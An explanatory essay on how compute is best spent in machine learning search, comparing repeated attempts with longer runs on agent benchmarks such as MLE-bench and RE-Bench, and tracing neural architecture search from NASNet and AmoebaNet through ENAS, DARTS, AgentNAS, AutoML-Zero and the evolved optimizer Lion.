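Eight attempts doubled o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to 34%. If it had had the same 16.9% chance in every contest, its chance of at least one medal in eight attempts would have been 1 − 0.831⁸, or 77%. On the same assumption, six attempts by GPT-4o would have reached 42%. Equal odds are the most favourable case for repetition. At the other extreme, an agent that always won a medal in 16.9% of the contests and never in the rest would stay at 16.9% however often it tried. An agent with a 49% chance in about 26 contests and no chance in the other 49 would match o1-preview's results at both one attempt and eight.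 The real odds surely varied more than that, but the gap between 77% and 34% is entirely due to their being unequal. Most of the gap came from contests in which the agent almost never won a medal.

A fixed threshold tends to produce such lopsided odds. Suppose an agent's scores in a contest are normally distributed. If the medal threshold is one standard deviation above its mean, the agent needs four attempts for an even chance of a medal. It needs 30 if the threshold is two standard deviations above, about 510 at three, and about 22,000 at four. Raising the agent's average by one standard deviation could therefore help as much as hundreds of extra attempts in a hard contest, but would add almost nothing in one where the agent already medals every time.

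A more recent set of runs has the same pattern. *MLE-World* (2026), on predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, includes results for 17 MLE-bench contests. In nine of them no submission earned a medal, and one contest accounted for 17 of the 31 golds. Best-of-k may well be improving an agent's solutions even in contests where the medal count stays at zero. In one image contest, 150 human teams share a perfect score, so a submission that scored 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal.

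The pass@k figures also assume that the best of the k submissions is always chosen. A contest counts as a success if any submission earns a medal, but a real entrant has to pick one without knowing which would earn it. MLE-bench lets agents check that a submission is valid but doesn't tell them its score. The 34.1% is therefore an upper limit on the medal rate with eight attempts, and choosing by an imperfect score would have produced a lower rate.

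### Where MLE-bench stands in late 2026

Better agents have raised scores much more than repeated attempts did. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave single agents six hours per contest on the type of GPU that OpenAI had used in 2024. Claude Opus 5 won medals in 72.4% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.0%. When the two took turns on a shared set of files, still within six hours, they won medals in 78.2%. Eight attempts had roughly doubled o1-preview's medal rate, while a 2026 agent achieved more than four times o1-preview's single-attempt rate with one attempt and a quarter of the time per attempt.

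Some published scores on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* are easy to misread. The highest entry on the public leaderboard in April 2026 was 77.8%, but it is marked for known leakage because the agent's makers disclosed that it used test answers exposed by flaws in some contests. The best unmarked entry scored 61.3%. Many researchers also report results on only the 22 easier contests. On those, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an increase from 37.9% to 72.7% for a small open model after training on similar tasks.

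Repeating a current agent can add very little. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports three 24-hour runs of an agent for long research tasks on all 75 contests. The average run won medals in 70.2% of the contests, and at least one of the three runs won a medal in 72.0%. If the odds had been the same in every contest, that figure would have been 97%. Instead, the agent won about 158 of a possible 162 medals in 54 contests and none in the other 21. A fourth run would probably have added a contest or two to the 54.

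Results on the hardest contests support the same conclusion. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests on the 15 contests that OpenAI had rated most complex, no agent won medals in more than 46.7%, whether it worked alone, restarted with a clean memory or handed over to another model from the same company. Claude Opus 5 alternating with GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 62.2%. The two models built on each other's work, so this isn't a test of independent attempts. But it suggests that some of the remaining contests were too hard for one family of models but not impossible, and that trying a different kind of attempt helped more there than repeating the same kind.

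### The RE-Bench curve that did not bend

RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research problems, avoids two of these complications. Its tasks have continuous scores, so an attempt can improve the result without crossing a medal threshold, and an agent that can see its scores can pick its best attempt. The human results also come from conditions that favored high scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had eight hours per task, were told to get the highest score they could, and were allowed to use AI tools.

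METR staff writing on joelbkr had mistakenly forecast a plateau because agents at the time, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were clumsy. They once thought they saw a slight levelling between 12 and 20 attempts, but it disappeared as they collected more data.

Exponential tails produce logarithmic returns. If scores were normally distributed, the first doubling would add 0.56σ and the sixth, from 32 attempts to 64, only 0.27σ. The reader of the post who expected somewhat worse than logarithmic returns was in effect predicting tails like those of a normal distribution. Over the first 20 attempts, the difference between the two predictions is small enough for noise to hide, but they diverge at 1,000 attempts and beyond.

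Clumsy agents may benefit most from repeated attempts. An agent that often breaks its own code but occasionally makes no mistakes has a low mean score and a wide spread, and best-of-k keeps only its best attempt. METR staff seem to have been surprised because they judged the agents by their typical attempts, while the best-of-k curve depends on the exceptional ones.

### One long attempt or several short ones

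Extra compute can also go into making each attempt longer. If scores are normally distributed, one attempt of double length beats the better of two ordinary attempts on average when the extra time raises the mean score by more than 0.56σ. The required gain shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The best of ten long attempts beats the best of 20 short ones if the mean rises by more than 0.33σ, and the best of 100 beats the best of 200 if it rises by more than 0.24σ. These thresholds assume that length doesn't change the spread of scores and that the searcher can identify the best attempt.

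Older agents made poor use of long runs. When Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per MLE-bench contest instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. With six separate 24-hour attempts, the rate was 17.0%. Each added attempt contributes less than the one before, so the rate with four must be at least 13.7%. Four short runs therefore did better than one long run with slightly less compute, and they could have finished in a day instead of four. Part of the difference is that only the short runs had a perfect judge. During the long run, the medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a good solution with a worse one that it judged to be better.

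METR staff report a similar result in a footnote to RE-Bench. A single attempt typically levelled off over time, even though the best of many attempts kept improving. An agent with a long time limit could match the best of many attempts by restarting at intervals and keeping its best solution. Wang and colleagues also saw single attempts level off with their 27-billion-parameter model on the graph task, where the mean score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The standard deviation was 11.8, so keeping the better of two 6-hour attempts should add nearly ten times as much to the mean score as the extra 6 hours did.

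The strongest agents of late 2026, by contrast, did better with one long run than with the better of two half-length runs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 engineering problems with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and scored the results on cases hidden from the agents. On five of the problems, it included a randomised comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worked either once for the full time or twice for half the time. A half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full one on average. Taking the better of two half-length runs recovered 6.3 of those points with a perfect judge, but only 4.0 when the choice was based on the cases the agents could see. Two short runs did not beat the single long run on any of the five problems.

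On the same benchmark, extra attempts help much more when clock time is fixed instead of compute, because eight full-length attempts can run side by side. With a perfect judge, the best of eight scored 13.7 to 18.3 points above the average attempt for the seven strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, averaged 54.6% per attempt and reached 68.3% with the best of eight. A laboratory with spare machines and a deadline would gain a lot from parallel attempts on this benchmark, but one with a fixed amount of compute would do better to run each attempt to full length before using compute on another.

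The gains from more attempts and from longer ones can be compared per doubling of compute. Running eight attempts instead of one takes three doublings. For GPT-6 Astra, this added 14.1 points, or 4.7 per doubling, while each doubling of its time limit added about 5. For Claude Fable 5.2, the corresponding figures are 4.6 points from more attempts and about 10 from the last doubling of time. Cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 gained about 11 points in total when Cole and colleagues raised the time limit 128-fold, or under two points per doubling. DeepSeek's best of eight added 11.0 points with three doublings. In these tests, the weaker agents gained more per doubling from extra attempts than from extra time, and the reverse was true of the strongest.

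A short time limit can also change how an agent works before time runs out. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model apparently plans a smaller project from the start when it has less time. Splitting a budget into short attempts may therefore reduce the scope of each attempt as well as cut off its final hours of work.

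The benefit of longer runs is also limited. On two of the OWE-Bench problems, one more hour after a full-length run added half a point. On MLE-bench, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, doubled their agent's time from 24 to 48 hours, and its medal rate rose from 70.7% to 76.0%. They take this as a sign that more time was still helping the agent win medals. But the difference is four contests, with only one run at each length, so a good part of it could be chance. Two extra days of repeated runs gained the ScienceFlow agent 1.8 points over its average run, but the two systems use different models and search methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

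### The minimum size of a useful attempt

Each attempt has to be long enough to finish the task, however little compute a short attempt uses. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured compute in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads or writes. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it, and compared that number with how long a skilled person would need.

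The minimum number of tokens rose with the length of the task as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so it was about five to ten times as high for a task that takes a person ten times as long. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude. AISI says that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

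Running more attempts doesn't help if each one has too small a budget to finish the task. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so if p is zero, the result is zero for every k. A budget of 100 million tokens allows one attempt of that size, ten of 10 million or 100 of 1 million. Making 100 attempts gives an agent the most chances at tasks that need less than a million tokens, but no chance at tasks that need more. In AISI's set of cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were first solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

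The minimum could fall for two reasons. It is the lowest figure among the runs AISI observed, so more runs would tend to lower it, and better models can solve some tasks with fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from large budgets, which agrees with OWE-Bench's results for the strongest agents. In one of AISI's simulated computer networks, which an expert would need about 20 hours to break through, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, thirty attempts of a million tokens each would all have failed, although together they would have used as much compute as one attempt of 30 million tokens.

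## What thousands of GPU-days bought in neural architecture search

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain searched for neural network designs on hundreds of GPUs at a time and found networks that matched or beat the best that people had designed. By 2019, others had come within about a tenth of a percentage point of those results on a standard test, with searches that took a few GPU-days. Most of the reduction in compute came from people devising a better search space and a way to score candidates without training each one.

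### A controller that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. For each layer, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across an image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers supply the input, basing each choice on the ones before it. A program then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The network's accuracy on 5,000 other images determines the controller's reward.

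The controller learns by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they have led to high rewards. After a batch of m networks, its parameters move in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in network k, P is the probability the controller gave to that choice, Rₖ is the network's reward and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes all of a network's choices more likely if its reward is above the average, and less likely if it is below. Because the reward covers the whole network, a single result can't show which choice helped. Identifying the useful choices takes many networks, each of which needs a full training run.

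Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, for a total of 800 networks on 800 GPUs. They picked a winner after training 12,800 networks. This was equivalent to 16 rounds in which later networks could benefit from earlier ones, so the search was very broad but fairly shallow. A follow-up paper from the same group and *AutoML* (2019), a survey of automated machine learning, both give the running time as 28 days. That makes 22,400 GPU-days, or 1.75 per network.

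The first version of the search found a 15-layer network that misclassified 5.50% of the test images. Zoph and Le then changed the search space by fixing the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and having each layer the controller chose stand for a block of three. This search found a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best human-designed networks of the time, two versions of DenseNet, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. The final network was about as accurate as these, but nearly half of the improvement from 5.50% to 3.65% came from widening it after the search.

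### Searching for a cell

The follow-up reduced the compute needed by narrowing the search. People who design image networks tend to find one good module and repeat it many times, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, fixed the overall layout and searched only for two small modules, or cells. One cell keeps the image the same size and the other halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and each block takes two inputs, applies an operation to each and combines the results. The 13 permitted operations already appeared often in published networks. The researchers built the full network, called NASNet, by stacking copies of the cells, and chose the number of copies themselves.

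The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, about an eleventh of the earlier total. (A footnote in the paper labels both totals as GPU-hours, but 500 GPUs for four days is 48,000 GPU-hours.) The search also covered more candidates, about 20,000, because each took only a tenth of a GPU-day. Newer GPUs explain perhaps a factor of two, and smaller networks and shorter training probably explain most of the rest.

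A NASNet with 3.3 million parameters also had a lower error on CIFAR-10, at 3.41% compared with 3.65% for Zoph and Le's best network, which had 37.4 million parameters. An improved training technique contributed, but the main change was the search space. Larger versions of NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. That was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. SENet, a human-designed network still unpublished at the time, had also reached 82.7%, but it needed almost 80% more arithmetic per image.

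### Three ways to search the same space

Fixing the search space made it possible to test how much the method of proposing candidates matters. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) compared reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and random search in the NASNet space, using the same code to build, train and score the networks. Each run tried 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning and evolutionary search first, then ran each of the three methods five times. Those 15 runs come to about 47,000 GPU-days, roughly twice the total for the original 800-GPU search.

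The evolutionary search keeps a population of 100 networks. It chooses each parent by drawing 25 networks at random and taking the most accurate. The child differs from its parent in at most one connection or operation. When a child joins the population, the oldest network is removed, whereas earlier versions of the method removed the worst. A network that scored well by luck therefore can't stay for long, and its design survives only if copies of it also score well when trained from scratch.

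In a comparison by Real and colleagues, cited by Elsken and colleagues, evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. The gap was about 2 percentage points for the small networks trained during the search. After the team enlarged the best networks and trained them for longer, it shrank to about half a point, with an error of about 4% for random search and about 3.5% for the other two. Elsken and colleagues also cite another team's comparison, in which the error was 3.9% for random search and 3.75% for evolution.

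Evolution and reinforcement learning differed more in how quickly they improved than in their final results. Evolution got halfway to its eventual accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning needed. By 20,000 networks, both seemed to be approaching the same accuracy, with random search below them. Real and colleagues thought random search might find equally good networks if it ran for a very long time, using a great deal of compute. Evolution's early lead matters most to people who don't have enough compute to search until accuracy levels off. Its networks also needed less arithmetic than those from reinforcement learning, for about the same accuracy.

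These runs used equal compute and clock time, and each of the 450 GPUs trained about 44 networks in sequence. The comparison suggests that learning from earlier results lowered the final error by half a point. Random search has an advantage if clock time matters more than compute. A candidate took just under four hours on average, so someone with 20,000 GPUs could have run the entire random search in an afternoon, which isn't possible with evolution.

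### Scoring candidates without training them

All of these searches trained each candidate from scratch, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights and shares them among candidates. ENAS starts with one large network that contains every permitted operation at every position and every permitted connection between them. Each candidate is a part of this network, so two candidates that use the same operation at the same position also use the same weights there.

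ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, a controller samples a candidate for each small batch of training images, and the training algorithm adjusts only the weights that candidate uses. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images takes about 350 batches, so it can use up to 350 different candidates. In the second phase, the weights stay fixed while the controller samples more candidates, and ENAS uses those weights to score each one on a batch of validation images. The scores train the controller much as in the original 800-GPU search. At the end, ENAS samples several candidates and trains only the best-scoring one from scratch.

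Scoring a candidate this way takes a moment instead of hours. The whole search ran on one GPU in less than 16 hours, and Pham and colleagues estimated that it used less than a thousandth of NASNet's GPU time. The network it found had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size. Other researchers later reran ENAS with a separate stage for choosing the final network, and this full procedure took 6 GPU-days, a smaller reduction to about one three-hundredth of NASNet's total.

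Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with separate candidates altogether. Where ENAS picks one operation for each position, DARTS runs all of them and takes a weighted sum of their outputs:

y = α₁o₁(x) + α₂o₂(x) + … + αₘoₘ(x)

Here x is the input, o₁ to oₘ are the permitted operations, and the α values are never negative and add up to 1. Because the α values can vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust the architecture as well as the network's weights. The search alternates between improving the weights on training images and improving the α values on validation images. The final network uses the operation with the largest α at each position.

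These two methods replaced most of the breadth with a human idea. A DARTS search on one GPU is a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so it has great depth but almost no breadth, meaning separate attempts. It can also fail in ways that training each candidate would have revealed. *DARTS+* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 categories, DARTS produced cells full of connections that just pass their input along. Stopping the search early prevented this and cut the search to 0.2 GPU-days.

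### Random search in a well-designed space

Li and Talwalkar (2019) pointed out in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that these less compute-intensive methods had never been fairly compared with random search. The ENAS team had compared its search with a single random network, and the DARTS team had used the best of 24 on CIFAR-10, whereas the searches themselves had scored thousands of candidates.

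Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and combined it with the early-stopping method that Li, Jamieson and colleagues had developed for hyperparameter tuning. Each candidate network began with one pass through the training data. The best quarter continued for four times as long, and this repeated up to a limit of 300 passes. The search covered more than 700 networks in 9 GPU-days. The table compares it with other searches on CIFAR-10. All the networks have between 2 and 5 million parameters and were trained with similar aids, but the search spaces and GPUs weren't all the same.

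| Search | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, rerun by the DARTS team | 6 | 2.91% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Best of 24 random networks | 4 | 3.29% |

Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS. Over ten training runs, the network it found had an average error of 3.03% and a best of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% that Pham and colleagues had published for ENAS. On a test of predicting words in newspaper text, where lower scores are better, random search scored 56.4 and ENAS had a published score of 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce when they retrained the ENAS network.

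They also tried random search with weight sharing, which randomly picks both the candidates that train the shared weights and the ones scored afterwards. Its error was 2.85%, compared with 2.78% for DARTS. That difference could be noise, though six repeats of the whole random search averaged 2.92%. So once candidates took little compute to score, a learned method of choosing them added very little.

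Compute rises 500-fold from the bottom row of the table to the top, and error falls by 0.64 points. DARTS achieved about 80% of that improvement with 10 GPU-days.

Random samples do well in these spaces because people had already excluded most of the bad networks. They had fixed the layout, limited the operations to ones that had worked well before, and worked out how to enlarge and train the result. In the terms used earlier for best-of-k, they had raised the average score μ and narrowed the spread σ, and a narrow spread leaves little for any search to gain. This wouldn't hold in a space where good candidates are rare.

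The training method could matter more than the search. Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, lowered the error of the same 3.3-million-parameter NASNet from 3.41% to 2.65%. That improvement is larger than the half-point difference between evolution and random search after Real and colleagues spent 3,150 GPU-days on each run.

### The records and what lasted

One defense of the large searches is that they set records first, and that the methods that used less compute came later and built on their search spaces. AmoebaNet-A, the best network that Real and colleagues evolved, set a new ImageNet record with 83.9% accuracy. They also describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs.

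Much of the record was due to size, however. AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% at about the same size as NASNet, and enlarging it to 469 million parameters added the other 1.1 points. Real and colleagues left out SENet, a human design that had already reached 82.7%, because it had been tested on a different version of the data. If SENet is included anyway, the advantage of the searched networks at ordinary sizes was mainly efficiency. AmoebaNet-A needed 23 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 42 billion for SENet.

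A more persuasive defence is that a search has to run only once, so 2,000 GPU-days is a modest amount of compute when spread over many uses of the result. Zoph and colleagues reused the cell they had found on tiny CIFAR-10 images in a system that locates objects in photographs, and beat the previous best published result by 4 points. A small version for mobile phones was 3.1 points more accurate than earlier networks of similar size.

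AmoebaNet-D, a relative of the evolved networks, won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training to a set accuracy on ImageNet. Training it cost $49.30, 16% less than the runner-up, a human-designed ResNet. But Real and colleagues had made AmoebaNet-D partly by hand. They looked at which mutations were still helping late in an evolutionary run, applied them to an evolved network themselves, and then adjusted the training for speed. The search had identified a promising kind of change, and extending it by hand was faster than continuing with random mutations would have been.

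In language modelling, human designs regained the lead. Zoph and Le had also searched for a cell that predicts the next word, and theirs set a record perplexity of 62.4. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) In the results Li and Talwalkar collected, the LSTM, a human design from 1997, reached 57.3 with better training and 54.4 with both better training and an improved output layer. The best cell found by search reached 55.5.

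The search spaces and methods have stayed in use longer than most of the networks they produced. ENAS and DARTS both searched for NASNet-style cells, and as of 2026 researchers still use the evolutionary method from the AmoebaNet work.

### Language models as network designers

Earlier searches depended on people to supply a good starting design and a search space around it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that gives both jobs to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first phase, the model inspects the data, proposes up to eight networks at a time with training settings, and reads the results before proposing more. In the second phase, it turns the best network into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each slot. In the last phase, a conventional search, by default the AmoebaNet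 evolutionary method, looks for the best combination of modules. The first and last phases each try at most 160 networks, with at most an hour of GPU time per trial.

Jeong and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks, including image recognition, heart recordings and the outcomes of chess games. AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of them, although most tasks were run only once. The average cost per task was $58.12, of which $12.96 went to the language model and the rest to GPU rental. Costs ranged from $11.64 to $101.78 per task.

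| Search | Networks tried | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 22,400 |
| NASNet | about 20,000 | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet, one run | 20,000 | 3,150 |
| AgentNAS, average task | at most 320 | 11 |

The GPUs and tasks differ, so the table shows only rough scale. Cheaper hardware also accounts for part of the fall in price. At the GPU rental rate Jeong and colleagues used, 2,000 GPU-days would cost about $3,900.

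AgentNAS takes more compute than weight sharing because it trains every candidate separately. On ten of the tasks, it used about 3,400 GPU-hours in total, compared with 317 for a successor of DARTS that ran on a faster type of GPU. AgentNAS had the lower error on nine of them. A laboratory that wants the best network might well accept the extra compute, but the newer method hasn't reduced the compute needed for architecture search below its 2019 level.

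The language model made rapid progress and then levelled off. Its best network from the first phase beat the published results on 10 of the 17 tasks. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The later evolutionary search lowered the average error by a further 1.3 to 2.2 points on three of them, but brought no improvement on the test data for the other three. These figures compare up to 320 networks with up to 160, so some of the gain could come from more attempts. In several cases, though, switching to evolution also beat asking the language model for more proposals with the same total budget. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the model treats each proposal as a new design, while evolution tests combinations of parts more systematically.

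The choice of search space again mattered more than the choice of search method. Random search and evolution each won on three of the six tasks in the space the language model had built. In that space, 160 random networks also did far better than 1,000 from einspace, a much more general space of networks built from basic operations.

| Task | Error after 160 random networks, AgentNAS space | Error after 1,000 random networks, einspace |
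|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | 0.46% | 12.99% |
| Classifying tiled images | 11.28% | 69.10% |
| Predicting chess results | 33.51% | 38.54% |

AgentNAS also chose its own training settings, which probably accounts for some of the difference on the first two tasks. Jeong and colleagues retrained its final networks with einspace's settings, and those networks still beat the best evolved einspace networks on all three tasks. The margin shrank on the first two and grew slightly on chess.

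AgentNAS can work with only a few hundred trials largely because its language model was trained on the research literature. On a task about fluid flowing through porous material, all three Claude models tested began with Fourier neural operators, a type of network that researchers had already developed for the kind of equations that describe such flow. The language model now supplies the knowledge that researchers once built into the search space by hand, and much of that knowledge came from earlier human-guided iteration.

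Building a good search space is also harder for the models than proposing a good network. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, found strong networks in the first phase but wrote some defective modules in the second. On the language identification task, the error rose from 2.44% to 52.88% after the evolutionary search. Even a working space can omit the option needed to improve the network. On the fluid task, every alternative that Claude Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same basic calculation, and evolution found nothing better. The larger Claude Opus wrote a module with a simpler version of that calculation, and evolution selected it and improved the network.

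## When evolution beats random search: AutoML-Zero and evolved optimizers

Architecture searches mostly combine layers that people have already designed, and random search does nearly as well in these spaces as more sophisticated methods. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) instead searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. Working programs are so rare in that space that random search is close to useless, and evolutionary search can be thousands of times more efficient.

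### A program in three parts

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and sets the variables' starting values. Predict takes one example, such as an image, and outputs a number as its prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the variables. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error.

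Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices in a small memory. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplication, cosine and the product of a matrix and a vector. They left out derivatives, so the search had to build gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its error, from simpler operations.

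The search uses AmoebaNet's evolutionary method, which removes the oldest candidate in each cycle, but starts from a population of empty programs. When it copies a parent, it makes one random change 90% of the time. The change may add or delete a line, completely rewrite one of the three functions, or alter one detail of a line, such as a constant.

AutoML-Zero had to evaluate programs very quickly to try enough of them, so it used tiny training tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, using images compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

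Many mutations also change the code without changing what it computes, for instance by adding a line whose result nothing uses. To catch these, the system runs each new program through ten training steps and ten test examples, and turns its 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches an earlier program's, the system reuses that program's score. This made the search four times as fast, and abandoning weak programs partway through their evaluation sped it up by another factor of five.

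### How rare a working program is

To measure how sparse the space is, Real and colleagues generated random programs for some very easy problems and counted how many beat a standard hand-written solution. Each problem was to fit a linear formula to data, with or without a constant term. Sometimes the search had to find the whole program, and sometimes only the Learn function. They then ran evolution with the same total number of evaluations.

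| What the search had to find | Random programs per success | Evolution's success rate relative to random search |
|---|---|---|
| Learn function, no constant term | 1 million | 2.9 times |
| Whole program, no constant term | 10 million | 5.6 times |
| Learn function, with constant term | 1 billion | 150 times |
| Whole program, with constant term | 1 trillion | 23,000 times |

Evolution's advantage over random search grows with difficulty because evolution can keep partial solutions. Suppose a program needs four particular lines, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a random draw. Getting all four at once takes a trillion draws on average. If each correct line improved the score, a search that kept each correct line would need only about 4,000 draws. The measured advantage is much smaller, presumably because many half-finished programs score no better than an empty one.

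On the hardest problem, evolution still needed about 43 million programs per success. Each run tested 10,000 programs, so only about one run in 4,300 succeeded. The runs are independent and could all happen at once, but random search would need 23,000 times as many processors to do as well in the same time.

These figures come from a setting that favored random search, because Real and colleagues had restricted the programs to the necessary operations and the correct length. On data generated by small neural networks, random search found nothing, while evolution recovered the formula of the network that produced the data. When evolution had to handle 100 such networks with different weights, it also arrived at backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the error.

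Architecture search gave such a different result because good candidates are common in its search spaces. If one candidate in ten is good enough, seven random draws give an even chance of finding one, and learning from earlier results can't save much. If only one in a trillion is good enough, an even chance takes about 700 billion draws. Best-of-k is therefore reasonable when good candidates are common, but when they are rare, the search also needs to build on earlier results.

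### What a trillion programs found

For their main experiments, Real and colleagues removed the restrictions and used 10,000 processor cores for five days per run, or 50,000 core-days. In a competition entry about the work, they put the number of programs evaluated in a single run at a trillion, which works out to roughly 230 per core per second.

Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also called *AutoML-Zero*, describe the order in which familiar techniques appeared. The earliest useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. The search then found a faulty version of gradient descent, which later mutations corrected. It later added refinements, including several that researchers had already published. The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs, scaled its gradients to a standard length and summed its weights over the course of training. Removing the summed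 weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with only 0.2 for removing the noise.

In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. On full-size images, the best of the 20 scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for the neural network and 77.7% for a linear model. Real and colleagues tuned both baselines with as much compute as they used to find and tune the evolved program, so the comparison was fair. But a two-layer network was a very weak baseline in 2020, and the search space couldn't express convolution, which most image networks relied on.

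### More processors or more runs

Real and colleagues also tested how the number of processors affects the results, using a simplified search that took about 12 hours. Each processor evolved its own population and exchanged programs with the others through a server. The table shows results from 100 runs for each number of processors.

| Processors | Average best accuracy | Runs that beat a linear model | Runs that beat a neural network |
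|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 70.7% | 59% | 11% |

For the same running time, returns had not flattened by 100 processors. For the same total compute, however, several separate searches would probably have done better than one large one. Ten searches with ten processors each would have had a 93% chance of beating the linear model at least once, compared with 59% for a single search with 100. By the same calculation, the two arrangements would have done about equally well in a set of five-day runs with up to 1,000 processors. Evolutionary runs vary a lot because each depends on which lucky mutations come early, so separate searches give more chances at a good start.

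Four improvements to the search method, all devised by people, helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in processors. In the five-day runs, ten processors reached an average of 70.5% with the exchange of programs, the duplicate check, early stopping and a second source of training images. Without any of the four, 1,000 processors averaged 70.3%.

### How much was from scratch

The search began with empty programs, but the researchers had already made many of the decisions. They chose the 65 operations, the amount of memory, and a maximum length of 21 lines each for Setup and Predict and 45 for Learn. They also fixed the training loop, which shows a program one example at a time and so rules out techniques that work on batches. The operations include a step function and taking the larger of two numbers, which together supply the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, and its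 derivative.

Some evolved programs also needed manual correction after the search. They calculated their learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks, so they could fail badly on larger images. The researchers had to find the lines responsible by reading the code and replace them with constants they could tune, a process they describe as time-consuming.

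Real and Liang acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The case for the result in the competition entry was that each rediscovered technique had counted as an achievement when people first found it. The rediscoveries are fair evidence that evolution can find good algorithms in a space where they are very rare. They are weaker evidence that the search could extend machine learning, because people already knew what a good answer looked like when they chose the operations and tasks.

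Some evidence suggests that the search adapted its algorithms to the tasks instead of reproducing a fixed set of tricks. Real and colleagues started from a working neural network and cut the training time to a tenth. All 30 runs then evolved a learning rate that falls during training, compared with only 3 of 30 at the longer training time.

### Lion, an optimizer evolved from AdamW

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a similar method to search only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They wanted one good enough to replace AdamW, the usual choice. Their programs could be any length and use 45 mathematical functions. Good programs were rare in this space too, and the best of 2 million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

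They therefore started the whole population as copies of AdamW. Evolution then beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, although each of those had four times as much compute. Starting from a known optimizer makes the problem less sparse, because programs a few changes away from it are much more likely to work than random ones. It also means the search started from the product of years of human work.

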